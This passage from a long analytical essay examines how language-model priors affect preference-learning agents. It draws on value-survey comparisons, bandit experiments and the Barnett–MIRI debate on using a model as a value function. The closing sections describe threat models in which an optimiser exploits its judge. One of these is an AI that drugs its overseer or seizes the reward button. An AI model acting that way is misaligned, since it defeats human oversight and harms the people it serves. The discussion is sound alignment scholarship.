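| Hierarchical Bayes, with profile | 64.1% | 0.789 | 50.1% | 0.987 |

With profiles, the language model's prior improved log-loss for Americans and worsened it for Chinese buyers, but the rest of the table provides little evidence that the model describes Americans' preferences better.

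Accuracy rose significantly in both countries, so the trade-offs the model produced for Chinese buyers were roughly in the right direction. Chinese buyers' choices were also harder to predict from survey data. A prior fitted to 348 other Chinese buyers was right half the time, while one fitted to 284 Americans was right 64 per cent of the time. The language model achieved 61 per cent of the fitted prior's gain in accuracy over the uninformed prior in the United States and 53 per cent in China, which is not a large difference.

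Without profiles, the Chinese log-loss was 1.077, slightly better than the uninformed prior's. Neither this change nor the original worsening was statistically significant, so there may be no real effect to explain. The model was also made in China, but that would rule out a Western bias only if models reflected the values of the country where they were made.

The date of the survey is another possible explanation. The car prompts did not mention a year, and the Chinese market for electric cars has changed enormously since 2013. A model could therefore describe today's Chinese buyers correctly and still be wrong about the people surveyed.

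The car test is therefore poor evidence of a cultural bias, and with 100 test users per country it is too small to rule one out. Surveys of people's values cover far more countries.

### Comparing models with national surveys

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to 1,498 Pew Research questions with those of different groups of Americans. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which adds questions from other countries and from the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs about religion, family, politics and work. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared five GPT models with 107 countries and territories and found that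 the models' answers most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), naming a nationality in the prompt brought the later GPT models' answers closer to those of 71 to 81 per cent of the countries.

Current models show the same pattern. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared 40 countries' results on ten World Values Survey indicators with answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The paper placed each country and each model's answers on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with security to concern with tolerance and self-expression.

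When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so the global average would have been a better guess than any model's default. Naming the country cut the error to between 0.15 and 0.24. An agent that doesn't tell the language model where its user lives therefore takes a much larger risk than *Agentic-Priors* did, since even that paper's generic car prompt mentioned "urban China".

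The average error still ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five countries with the largest errors were Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Three of the four models also placed countries too far towards self-expression, Qwen most of all.

The models' picture of a country's values was also often out of date. For countries whose values had changed, it best matched a survey 4.5 to 7 years older, on average, than the latest one. Adding a year to the prompt helped little. Where a country's values had changed steadily in one direction, the models reproduced only 45 to 68 per cent of the change, so adding "2013" to the car prompts might not have been enough to correct them.

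Models from Chinese companies do not particularly resemble China. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) gave six models a 24-question survey that scores a country from 0 to 100 on six dimensions, such as individualism. It counted a model as strongly aligned with a country if their scores differed by 15 points or less on average. When prompted in English, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 met this standard for the United States. None of the three came within 20 points of China on average in either English or Chinese, even when the prompt told the model to answer as a Chinese person. The study compared the models with only these two countries, so it does not show that the United States is the best match for them.

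### Another language or a named country

Prompting a model in the user's language might help correct the prior, though it may not be enough. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that matching the prompt's language to the country helped in over 82 per cent of 240 comparisons. The table shows the average match between eight models' answers and Chinese survey answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

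| | Prompt in English | Prompt in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 |
| Model told to answer as someone from China | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| The same, with five real sets of survey results | 0.860 | 0.877 |

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, got a less encouraging result. They put 101 questions to four models (Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) for 13 combinations of language and country. Changing only the language moved Gemini's answers slightly closer to those of people who spoke it, and the other three models' answers slightly further away. The two studies may disagree because Liu and colleagues had each model estimate what percentage of people would choose each option, while Wedgwood and colleagues had it pick one. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which tested ten models,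 also found that naming a culture worked better than changing the language.

The way a prompt names the country matters too. Wedgwood and colleagues compared telling the model where the user was from, telling it to answer as if it were from there, and asking it how someone from there would answer. Asking how someone from there would answer worked best for three of the four models, and for Claude it was about as good as the alternatives. With GPT-5.4, it reduced the gap between the model's answers and the survey from 0.343 to 0.270. *Agentic-Priors* similarly prompts the model to act as an analyst who estimates another person's preferences.

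The gains were largest on religion, where countries differ in well-known ways, and small or negative on many questions about trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for example, did not predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. Smaller models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi did no better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini at predicting answers from the countries where people speak those languages.

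All these studies measure attitudes rather than what people would pay for an electric car or a shorter journey. A model could place China wrongly on a map of values and still give a reasonable estimate of what a Shanghai commuter would pay to save an hour. The surveys give reason to distrust a prior for an under-represented country, but they cannot show how inaccurate the prior's trade-offs are.

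### Whether the measurements are stable

A more basic objection is that a language model may not have a stable set of values to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They then reversed the order of the options, or had the model reply with the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

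They also re-examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. GPT-4o's answers produced a ranking of 11 countries when it had to favour one country in each pair, but when the researchers added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. Forcing a model to choose can therefore produce a preference. The questions in *Agentic-Priors* are less exposed to this problem because the model can answer that a feature is worth nothing.

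Khan and colleagues add that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid, and later work helps show which results are stable. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten survey questions in 30 wordings, and repeated one wording with different random seeds. In 42 per cent of valid model-question pairs, answers varied more across rewordings and repetitions than between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. A friendly or combative tone could move a model across the map by as much as the distance between real countries.

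All ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map, including four from Chinese developers, fell in its self-expressive half when the tone was neutral. The models therefore shared a general lean, although a single model's exact position meant little. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the lean comes more from the short English-language questionnaire than from the training data. That would matter less to a designer who also writes prompts in English, because the prior would have the same lean.

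Liu and colleagues also partly answer the objection. They shuffled the options and changed the examples in their prompts, then checked whether each model still matched the same countries best. The correlations with the original results were at least 0.966. This shows that the ranking of countries is stable, but a correlation would not reveal a change that worsened every country's match equally.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning that World Values Survey scores, the human data in the comparison, may not be comparable between countries outside the advanced post-industrial democracies. Some of the models' apparent error for those countries could therefore come from the survey.

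### A wrong centre and a narrow spread

A prior can fail a group by being centred on the wrong value, or by leaving too little room for differences between its members. Suppose the travellers in some country would pay an average of $\mu$ to save an hour, with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the prior is centred on $m$. The average squared error of the guess $m$ for a new traveller $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x - m)^2\right] = (\mu - m)^2 + \tau^2$$

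The first term arises because the prior is centred in the wrong place, and the second remains even if the centre is exactly right. A prior has the right width when its variance equals the sum of the two terms.

Suppose the true average is 20 francs and the standard deviation is 15. A prior centred too high, at 35, but with the correct standard deviation has a 95 per cent interval that still covers 83 per cent of travellers. The interval covers only 40 per cent if the prior is centred correctly at 20 but has a standard deviation of 4. This narrower prior also changes less in response to evidence. If a traveller's choices suggest that she would pay 50 francs, give or take 10, the estimate rises from 35 to about 45 with the wide prior, but only from 20 to about 24 with the narrow one.

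Comparisons of national averages cannot show whether a model's prior is too narrow. Daryani and colleagues, for instance, had each model estimate the distribution of a country's answers but used only the average. Studies in which a language model simulates many individual respondents are more informative, and Nguyen and Ahmad point to two from 2024. Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers can match a population's averages and still be unreliable for statistical inference, and Abdurahman and colleagues reported that simulated answers vary too little. In an extreme early case, Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 expressed more than 99 per cent approval of Joe Biden.

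Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, had six small models play survey respondents from 14 countries. Each prompt gave a person's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The real respondents' answers covered an average of 3.61 options per question, while the models' answers covered just over 2. Fine-tuning the models on other respondents' answers brought their answers closer to those of the people they were playing, but the average number of options covered fell to nearly 1. On a question about attending religious services, the tuned models mostly gave the most common human answer, although only 39 per cent of people had chosen it.

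The usual way of scoring such models encourages them to give only the most common answer. Suppose 60 per cent of a group choose one answer, 30 per cent another and 10 per cent a third. A model that always gives the most common answer agrees with a randomly chosen member 60 per cent of the time, but a model that gives the three answers at those rates agrees only $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 46$ per cent of the time, even though it matches the group's distribution of answers exactly.

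The models in this study have only 4 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may vary more. The main diversity score also compares simulated people from different countries, so it mixes differences between countries with differences within them. The count of options is better evidence of narrowness, and the drop after fine-tuning is too large to dismiss.

One possible remedy is to ask the model what share of a group would give each answer. Earlier research, cited by both Liu and colleagues and Daryani and colleagues, found this more accurate than sampling answers one at a time. For a preference prior, the prompt could ask what share of Swiss travellers would pay more than 50 francs to save an hour. Arcanjo and colleagues tried stated ranges and repeated answers, but not population shares.

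Simulated respondents could match the share of people who give each answer to every question and still miss how answers to different questions are correlated. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) argues that they must also reproduce these correlations, which a preference learner such as CAPE relies on.

The prior did poorly in the Chinese car test because of its centre. Replacing its fixed spread with the one fitted to Chinese survey data barely changed log-loss, which went from 1.150 to 1.159. Keeping the fixed spread but using the survey's centre lowered it to 0.998. The pattern was the same for American buyers, with a log-loss of 0.989 for the original prior, 1.010 with the survey's spread and 0.806 with the survey's centre. The centre includes both which features people like and how strongly they care about each one. Since accuracy rose in China while log-loss did not improve, the language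 model may have had the direction of many preferences right but their strength wrong.

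## How a biased prior affects an agent's first actions

Suppose an agent has a guess about what a person wants. Acting on the guess is worth 1 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong. The agent can also ask first, which costs 0.1, and then act only if the guess was right. If the guess is right with probability $p$, the expected values are

$$\text{act} = p - 10(1 - p), \qquad \text{ask} = p - 0.1$$

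Acting at once is better than asking only if $p$ is above 99 per cent. An agent whose prior gives the guess a 99.5 per cent chance of being right will therefore act, because it expects 0.945 from acting and 0.895 from asking. If such guesses are actually right 90 per cent of the time, acting is worth −0.1 on average, and asking would have been worth 0.8.

Too little confidence does much less harm than too much. An agent that is 95 per cent sure of guesses that are always right will ask unnecessary questions, but it loses only 0.1 each time.

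In general, the agent should act without asking about a person's preference only if its chance of being wrong is smaller than the reward lost by asking divided by the reward lost through a mistake. If asking reduces reward by 0.1 and a mistake reduces it by 10, the agent must be more than 99 per cent confident to skip the question, and this threshold rises to 99.99 per cent if a mistake reduces reward by 1,000. It is hard to check whether a prior deserves that much confidence. Even 300 correct guesses in a row show only, at the 95 per cent confidence level, that the error rate is below about 1 per cent.

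Mixing the prior with a broader one, as Zou and Liu did, helps here because a little doubt is enough to change the decision. If the agent gives 2 per cent of the weight to a component that assigns the guess a 50 per cent chance of being right, its confidence falls from 99.5 to 98.5 per cent, and it asks. If the original 99.5 per cent was correct, the agent loses 0.05 on average by asking.

### Priors that experience cannot correct

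In *Agentic-Priors*, a few observed choices often outweighed the prior. However, those choices came from existing datasets, so they didn't depend on what the program would have recommended. An agent's actions affect what evidence it receives, and a biased prior can lead it to avoid the actions that would produce evidence to correct the bias.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a biased prior can seriously affect AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives every computable environment a prior probability and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The prior depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. For a program that only predicts a computable sequence, changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors, but Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such guarantee.

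Their proof constructs what they call a dogmatic prior, which can make the agent follow almost any fixed rule of behaviour, $\pi$:

1. Start with an ordinary mixture of environments, $\xi$, in which rewards lie between 0 and 1.
2. Add an environment, $\nu$, that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but pays nothing for ever after the agent first departs from it.
3. Give $\nu$ a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ the remaining $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number.

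As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both environments predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. Departing from $\pi$ has an expected value of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, so the agent keeps following $\pi$ whenever it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it would keep following a $\pi$ that earns 0.06 even if another policy would earn 1.

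A booking assistant would have a prior like this if it were 95 per cent sure that the traveller would close her account the first time it booked anything but a coach. A successful coach booking is equally likely whether or not this is true, so the assistant would still be 95 per cent sure after booking a thousand coaches.

Leike and Hutter designed this prior to cause failure, and a language model is unlikely to supply one so extreme. Their result also has exceptions, such as a class of environments where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, in which a sufficiently patient agent eventually acts optimally. But the problem can arise even when the agent doesn't consider every computable environment. They note that a dogmatic prior can keep a Bayesian agent on any option that gives some reward in a bandit problem, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the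 proof to collections of environments that do not include the mixture itself.

A milder bias can prevent exploration for long enough to matter. Suppose each coach trip is worth 0.6 to the traveller, and a night train is worth either 0.9 or 0.2. One trip would reveal which. If the assistant gives the higher value a probability of 5 per cent, trying the train has an expected loss of 0.38 and an expected gain of 0.015 for each remaining trip, including the trial. The train is worth trying only if she has at least 26 trips left. With a probability of 30 per cent, four trips would be enough.

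Designers can force an agent to explore more than its prior recommends. Leike and Hutter describe a method that does this and eventually performs well on average in every computable environment. To achieve this, the agent has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Asking the person is safer, but as the first example showed, an overconfident agent expects no benefit from asking.

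### Starting a learner on simulated preferences

Experiments with bandit algorithms, which observe the reward only for the option they choose, show how much a prior from a language model helps or harms. These experiments usually measure regret, the total reward an algorithm loses compared with choosing the best option every time.

Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024), in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, had a language model play thousands of invented users and choose between pairs of options. They trained a standard bandit program, LinUCB, on these choices before it met any real users. LinUCB selects the option

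$$a = \arg\max_{a}\left[\hat\theta \cdot x_a + \alpha\sqrt{x_a^{\top} A^{-1} x_a}\right]$$

Here $x_a$ describes the user and the option, and $\hat\theta$ contains the weights learned so far, so the first term is the predicted reward. The second term is a bonus for options the program has little data on. The matrix $A$ grows with the data, which shrinks the bonus, and $\alpha$ sets the bonus's overall size.

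Simulated choices move $\hat\theta$ towards the language model's preferences and shrink the bonus as much as real choices would. In the simplest case, with one feature that always equals 1, $A$ starts at 1 and reaches 10,001 after 10,000 simulated choices. The bonus is then a hundredth of its original size, so it gives the program little incentive to test whether the simulated preferences were right.

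In the first experiment, the program chose among four styles of fundraising email. Simulated preferences from GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Small reduced regret over 1,000 rounds by 14 to 17 per cent. But GPT-4o simulated the donors, so this mostly shows that the language models produced similar preferences.

The second experiment is better evidence because it used choices that 1,970 survey participants made between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. Starting from 10,000 simulated users reduced regret by 19 to 20 per cent over the first 1,000 rounds, and the advantage shrank as real choices accumulated.

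Bayley and colleagues tested the method on the vaccine survey and two others. The table shows the percentage reduction in regret from 10,000 simulated choices, with 95 per cent margins of error. A negative number means that the simulated choices increased regret.

| | Vaccines | Immigration | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.5 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 1.6 | 3.8 ± 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 10.6 ± 1.0 | −1.4 ± 2.9 | 0.8 ± 0.9 |
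| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5 ± 1.2 | 0.0 ± 2.2 | 2.6 ± 0.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 7.1 ± 1.2 | 0.2 ± 2.1 | −2.5 ± 2.6 |

All four models helped on vaccines, but none clearly helped on immigration. Both negative results in the table are within their margins of error. The evidence of harm is a little stronger with fewer simulated choices. On travel, Qwen 3 increased regret by 1.4 per cent with 1,000 simulated choices and by 2.4 per cent with 3,000, both slightly more than the margin of error. Harm from the models' unaltered preferences was therefore small on average.

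Much larger harm appeared only in tests that reversed most of the simulated choices. With 70 per cent of GPT-4o's vaccine choices reversed, regret rose by 8 per cent for 1,000 simulated choices and by 32 per cent for 10,000. Replacing the same share with random choices did not make the program consistently worse than one with no simulated data.

Errors in a consistent direction can make a prior favour the option people usually reject, whereas random errors weaken the prior. If people choose one of two options 80 per cent of the time, reversing 70 per cent of their choices lowers that option's share to 38 per cent. Replacing the same proportion with random choices lowers it only to 59 per cent.

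Bayley and colleagues also estimated how far each model's simulated preferences were from people's real ones. Within each survey, the models with the smallest distance reduced regret the most. But calculating this distance requires people's real choices, so a new service could not use it to decide whether to trust a prior. A check may also go out of date when the model is updated. Simulated choices from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo about nine months older reduced regret more than those from the newer version on all three surveys.

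In the immigration survey, the program chooses which applicant to admit. Bayley and colleagues warn that a prior favouring some groups would affect these decisions as soon as the system went into use, before feedback could correct it, but they did not measure this effect.

### Language models that make the choices

In those experiments, the language model supplied a starting point and a conventional program made every choice. Other agents let the language model choose directly. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, separate these agents from ones in which the model predicts the reward of each option and a program chooses. In their version of the second design, the program asks for each prediction several times and scores the option by

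$$S(a) = \hat\mu_a + \beta\,\hat\sigma_a$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average prediction, $\hat\sigma_a$ is the spread of the predictions, and $\beta$ sets how much the program favours uncertain options. A designer can inspect these numbers and change $\beta$, which is harder when the model outputs only a choice. But the method explores only if the predictions vary, and *Agentic-Priors* found that the spread of repeated answers was too narrow.

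Berdica and colleagues found that neither design was usually necessary. Ordinary bandit programs were at least as accurate and cost much less to run when they received text as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The language model's predictions did help on some film-recommendation tasks where the reward depended on text. On one of these, average regret was 2.6 with the predictions and 10.2 with LinUCB.

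The names of the options can determine which one a language model chooses. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave three models a choice among options each worth a fixed 75, 50 or 25 points, so trying each option once would have revealed the best one. Only the labels varied. They were either random strings, ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", or descriptions whose value a model could guess from general knowledge. Helpful labels pointed to the best option, while in the misleading versions the labels of the best and worst options were swapped.

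The table shows regret in a scenario where the agent recommends clothing to a user, given her preferences and the climate. A score of 0 means the agent always chose the best option, and 1 means it always chose the worst. A standard bandit program that ignores the labels scored 0.15.

| | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Helpful ranks | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
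| Misleading ranks | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Helpful descriptions | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Misleading descriptions | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The misleading ranks are a harsh test, because calling the worst option "Highest" gives the model false information. The descriptions are more relevant to preference learning. A misleading description resembles a profile that misrepresents a user's tastes, which an agent should be able to discover from her reactions. Gemini largely ignored misleading labels in the other scenarios but often failed to recover from them here. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences for Qwen and OLMo are very large.

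The models explored much more when the payoffs were −25, −50 and −75, although the gaps between the options were the same. The researchers suggest that the models had learned from text what rewards normally look like, so they treated a positive payoff as good enough. Warning the models that labels might mislead, and telling them to explore, usually reduced regret when the labels were misleading but increased it when they were helpful. The effects varied widely between models and tasks.

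A model can also stick with an option that is no better than the alternative. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 search for gold on two planets, X and Y, over 100 rounds. In one version, both planets paid out 25 per cent of the time. The models almost always started with X. At the lowest temperature, they made at least four-fifths of their choices on a single planet in 90 to 97 per cent of runs, and switched after only 3 to 9 per cent of failures.

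This did not hurt the models' performance, since the planets were equally good. But a shopping agent with the same bias could send nearly all of a user's orders to one of two equally good sellers because that seller was listed first.

In the other version, planet X paid out 75 per cent of the time and planet Y 25 per cent. At the lowest temperature, the models chose X at least 95 per cent of the time and earned close to the maximum. They also tended to try X first, so the experiment does not show how well they would recover from a bad initial preference. Wang and colleagues allowed only one-token answers, which prevented the models from reasoning before they chose. Reasoning may reduce the problem but does not always remove it, since the models in *Semantic Bandits* could reason and still followed misleading labels.

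### Reducing the model's influence when it is wrong

One possible remedy is to keep checking the language model's predictions and give them less weight when they are poor. Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, tested this with LinUCB. In each round, the program chooses an option, and GPT-4o-mini predicts its reward before the program sees the result. The model also predicts the rewards of the options that the program did not choose. LinUCB learns from those predictions as if they were real observations, but gives each one a weight of

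$$w_t = 0.3\,e^{-10E_t}, \qquad E_t = 0.95\,E_{t-1} + 0.05\,e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the squared error of the prediction for the chosen option and $E_t$ is a running average of these errors.

They tried it on a news dataset, where the program recommended one of five articles in each of 100 rounds.

| | Regret after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| No language model | 32 |
| General question about rewards, fixed weight of 0.1 | 35 |
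| Question about which articles the user will click, fixed weight of 0.1 | 26 |
| Same question about clicks, weight adjusted for errors | 33 |

The best result, a 19 per cent reduction, came from a fixed weight. Adjusting the weight for errors did no better than leaving out the language model. Pershin and colleagues ran each condition once, so even the differences between 26 and 33 could be partly due to chance.

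They blame the adjustment for reducing the model's influence too much, and report that the weight fell below 0.02. But the running error settled between 0.05 and 0.08, and at those values their formula gives weights of 0.13 to 0.18, which are higher than the fixed weight of 0.1.

Low errors are also weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear. Only about 38 per cent of rounds included an article that the user had clicked, so a randomly chosen article had about an 8 per cent chance of a click. Always predicting 8 per cent would give an average squared error of about 0.07. Comparing the model with this simple forecast would better test whether its predictions were useful.

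Two other features limit how well the method protects an agent's early actions. The running error starts at zero, so the model has the most influence before the program has checked its predictions. The program also checks predictions only for options it chooses. If the model is right about the political news the program recommends but wrong about the chess news it avoids, the weight stays high and the mistake about chess can persist. This is a mild form of the problem Leike and Hutter described.

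Pershin and colleagues also tested fixed weights on a task where the program decides whether to eat a mushroom. The language model's predictions increased regret from 265 to 295, and to 365 when the prompt included more details of past mushrooms. They did not test the error adjustment on this task, but with the same settings, a single error of 5 points would have cut the weight to about a millionth. The adjustment would probably have removed bad predictions quickly and good ones almost as quickly, so the settings have to match the scale of the rewards.

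### Default choices and irreversible actions

The hotel-room experiment by Reusens and colleagues gives some idea of how a shopping agent's defaults could affect a purchase. An agent with any of the three models' default preferences would pay 600 Hong Kong dollars a night for club access, which is 163 more than it was worth to human guests on average. But the experiment measured survey choices and did not follow an agent that made real purchases and received complaints.

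For robots, the closest evidence comes from Clark and colleagues' four-legged robot. GPT-4's guesses were far less accurate without a user's ranking to correct them, so a robot that acted on the first guess would often move in the wrong way. The average error does not show whether GPT-4 favoured particular kinds of movement across users, which would be better evidence of bias.

Programming agents show more directly how a default can persist. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) examined language models that try to make code run faster on particular hardware. The models kept reusing common settings instead of adapting them to the size of the problem. The paper interprets this as a preference for information that fits what the models learned in training, but its experiments could not isolate familiarity as the cause.

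None of these experiments measured irreversible actions. Bandit problems are poorly suited to studying them, because a bad choice loses one round's reward and the agent can choose differently in the next round. Even in the mushroom task, where the program loses 35 points for eating a poisonous mushroom, it then continues to the next mushroom.

A biased prior can also reduce total regret while making the first action worse. Suppose a prior adds a loss of 50 on the first booking, then reduces the loss by 1 on each of the next 100. Total regret falls by 50, but a traveller who leaves after the first booking bears only the extra loss. A more informative experiment would record the first action separately, let the agent ask before acting, and end the task after a serious mistake.

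## The proposal to use a language model as the human value function

In most of the designs described so far, a language model gives an agent a starting point that a person's choices can then correct. A bolder proposal is to make the model's judgement the agent's goal. Barnett (2023) argued that this is feasible in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI alignment takes place. The post was addressed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about controlling very capable AI. All three replied.

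### Barnett's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Writers at MIRI had said it would be hard to specify an explicit function that rates outcomes as people would.
2. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones in text, openly and almost as well as an average person.
3. A later model that also handles images and other inputs could therefore be asked whether any given outcome is good, and its answers would make an adequate value function.

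For the first step, Barnett drew on Yudkowsky's 2007 parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which a machine grants wishes by bringing about whatever physical outcome the user describes. The user wants his mother out of a burning building and wishes for her to be far from its centre, but the wish doesn't require her to arrive alive. He also cares about her health and much else, so a safe wish would have to include a great many of his judgements.

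The second step depends on the difference between understanding human values and reporting them. An AI that understands what people value might still lie about it or stay silent, and then nobody could use it to score outcomes. GPT-4 gives its judgements when asked. If those judgements are good enough, a short program that queries the model can specify human values, however complicated they are.

Barnett did not claim that this would make an AI care about the function. In the comments on the essay, a reader asked whether he meant training an agent on a language model's ratings, assuming somebody had found a way to make the agent adopt the intended goal. Barnett said yes, with caveats, and thought the general strategy was more likely than not to work. He also conceded that a specification as good as human judgement might have strange flaws that appear only when a system optimises it to the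 extreme.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the difficulty is getting the right content into an AI's preferences, and that having it in the AI's predictions does little to help. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* explaining that the parable is about the complexity of human values, which matters because an AI's preferences would have to capture it.

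Bensinger argued that the two problems differ because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. Its predictions fail and training corrects them, whereas an AI with the wrong goals can predict just as well as one with the right goals. He was also unimpressed that the program was short, because an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment.

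Barnett replied that they were refuting something he had not said. He had written in his essay that MIRI never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, and his claim was about a usable function. His complaint is fair, but Bensinger's telephone example applies to the usable function too. People have always been able to ask each other for moral judgements, so a model that matches an average person must offer some further advantage. Other readers suggested that a model has such an advantage because it can answer millions of questions during training, with far more context than anyone could explain over the telephone.

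Soares objected that the hard part is singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", and that even a perfect score on ordinary moral dilemmas would not identify them. GPT-4 can already solve such dilemmas, such as what to do when a woman in labour needs to get to hospital and the car has a flat tyre. Barnett thought this undersold GPT-4's grasp of moral nuance and asked Soares to name something that people could do but models still could not by 2028. As a test, Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it suggests an indirect answer, such as acting on what people would conclude after careful thought.

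Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, which strengthens Barnett's second step. Their greater capability doesn't answer Soares, because their training text already includes the indirect proposals. As Soares acknowledged, his test isn't ideal, since it mainly measures whether a model can produce an original philosophical idea.

### What happens under strong optimisation

The third objection is the most serious for anyone who wants to use the function. Ratings can be accurate for the outcomes people normally consider and still fail when a powerful system searches for the highest-scoring outcome.

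A version of this dispute long predates GPT-4. Bill Hibbard had proposed that a superintelligent machine learn what makes people happy by recognising their expressions, voices and body language. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky recalls predicting that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that by the time such a machine could be built, a recogniser would be more accurate than any human and would not be fooled by the smiley faces. Barnett's argument makes this reply much more plausible, because a current language model could easily explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person. That removes one bad outcome, but the search can still find others that the model misjudges.

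*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* explains that a search for the world that a judge rates best favours worlds designed to impress the judge. A good world is unlikely to win, because its inhabitants would not spend all their time showing how happy they are.

Suppose one plan in a million is terrible but gets a higher rating than any sound plan. Someone who picks the highest-rated of 20 random plans will meet such a plan about once in 50,000 attempts, so the ratings will look excellent in ordinary tests. A system that searches ten million plans will find at least one such plan 99.995 per cent of the time, and will choose one because it is rated highest.

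Barnett and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in October 2024, in the comments on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Yudkowsky pointed out that a value function has to exist physically, for example as a person pressing a button. An AI may discover that drugging the person or seizing the button works better than doing what she wants. Barnett answered that judging a plan is usually easier than producing one, and that people can check a more capable system's work with AI tools that have no goals of their own. He expected the supervisors to stay in control almost always. GPT-4's good moral judgement is only weak evidence for this claim about future engineering.

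A year later, Barnett stood by the essay but regretted its careless wording. The main point, as Barnett restated it, was that many people around 2015 expected a general AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal so literally that the result would be disastrous, whereas language models usually do what the user means. This is a good argument against assuming that AI will misread instructions. But it differs from the essay's original argument because it concerns how models behave when they follow requests, and it does not show that a model's ratings would be a safe target for another system to maximise.

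Later writing has focused more on whether AI will have the right motives. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces a mix of strange drives that happen to earn high reward, and that these drives would lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* responds that the worry is serious but less alarming than they think. Neither argument depends on whether a model can answer moral questions correctly.

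### Present judgements or considered ones

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "human values". One participant in the discussion observed that Barnett and most commenters meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do. MIRI meant something closer to what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. GPT-4 can report the first kind of values. Working out the second would require new moral ideas, and the participant thought finding them would be about as hard as making scientific discoveries. He also doubted that the second definition was coherent.

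The choice of definition affects what an agent would do. A model trained only on text from 1700 would probably have rated slavery as tolerable. An agent that maximised the model's ratings would have kept acting on that judgement even if people later changed their minds.

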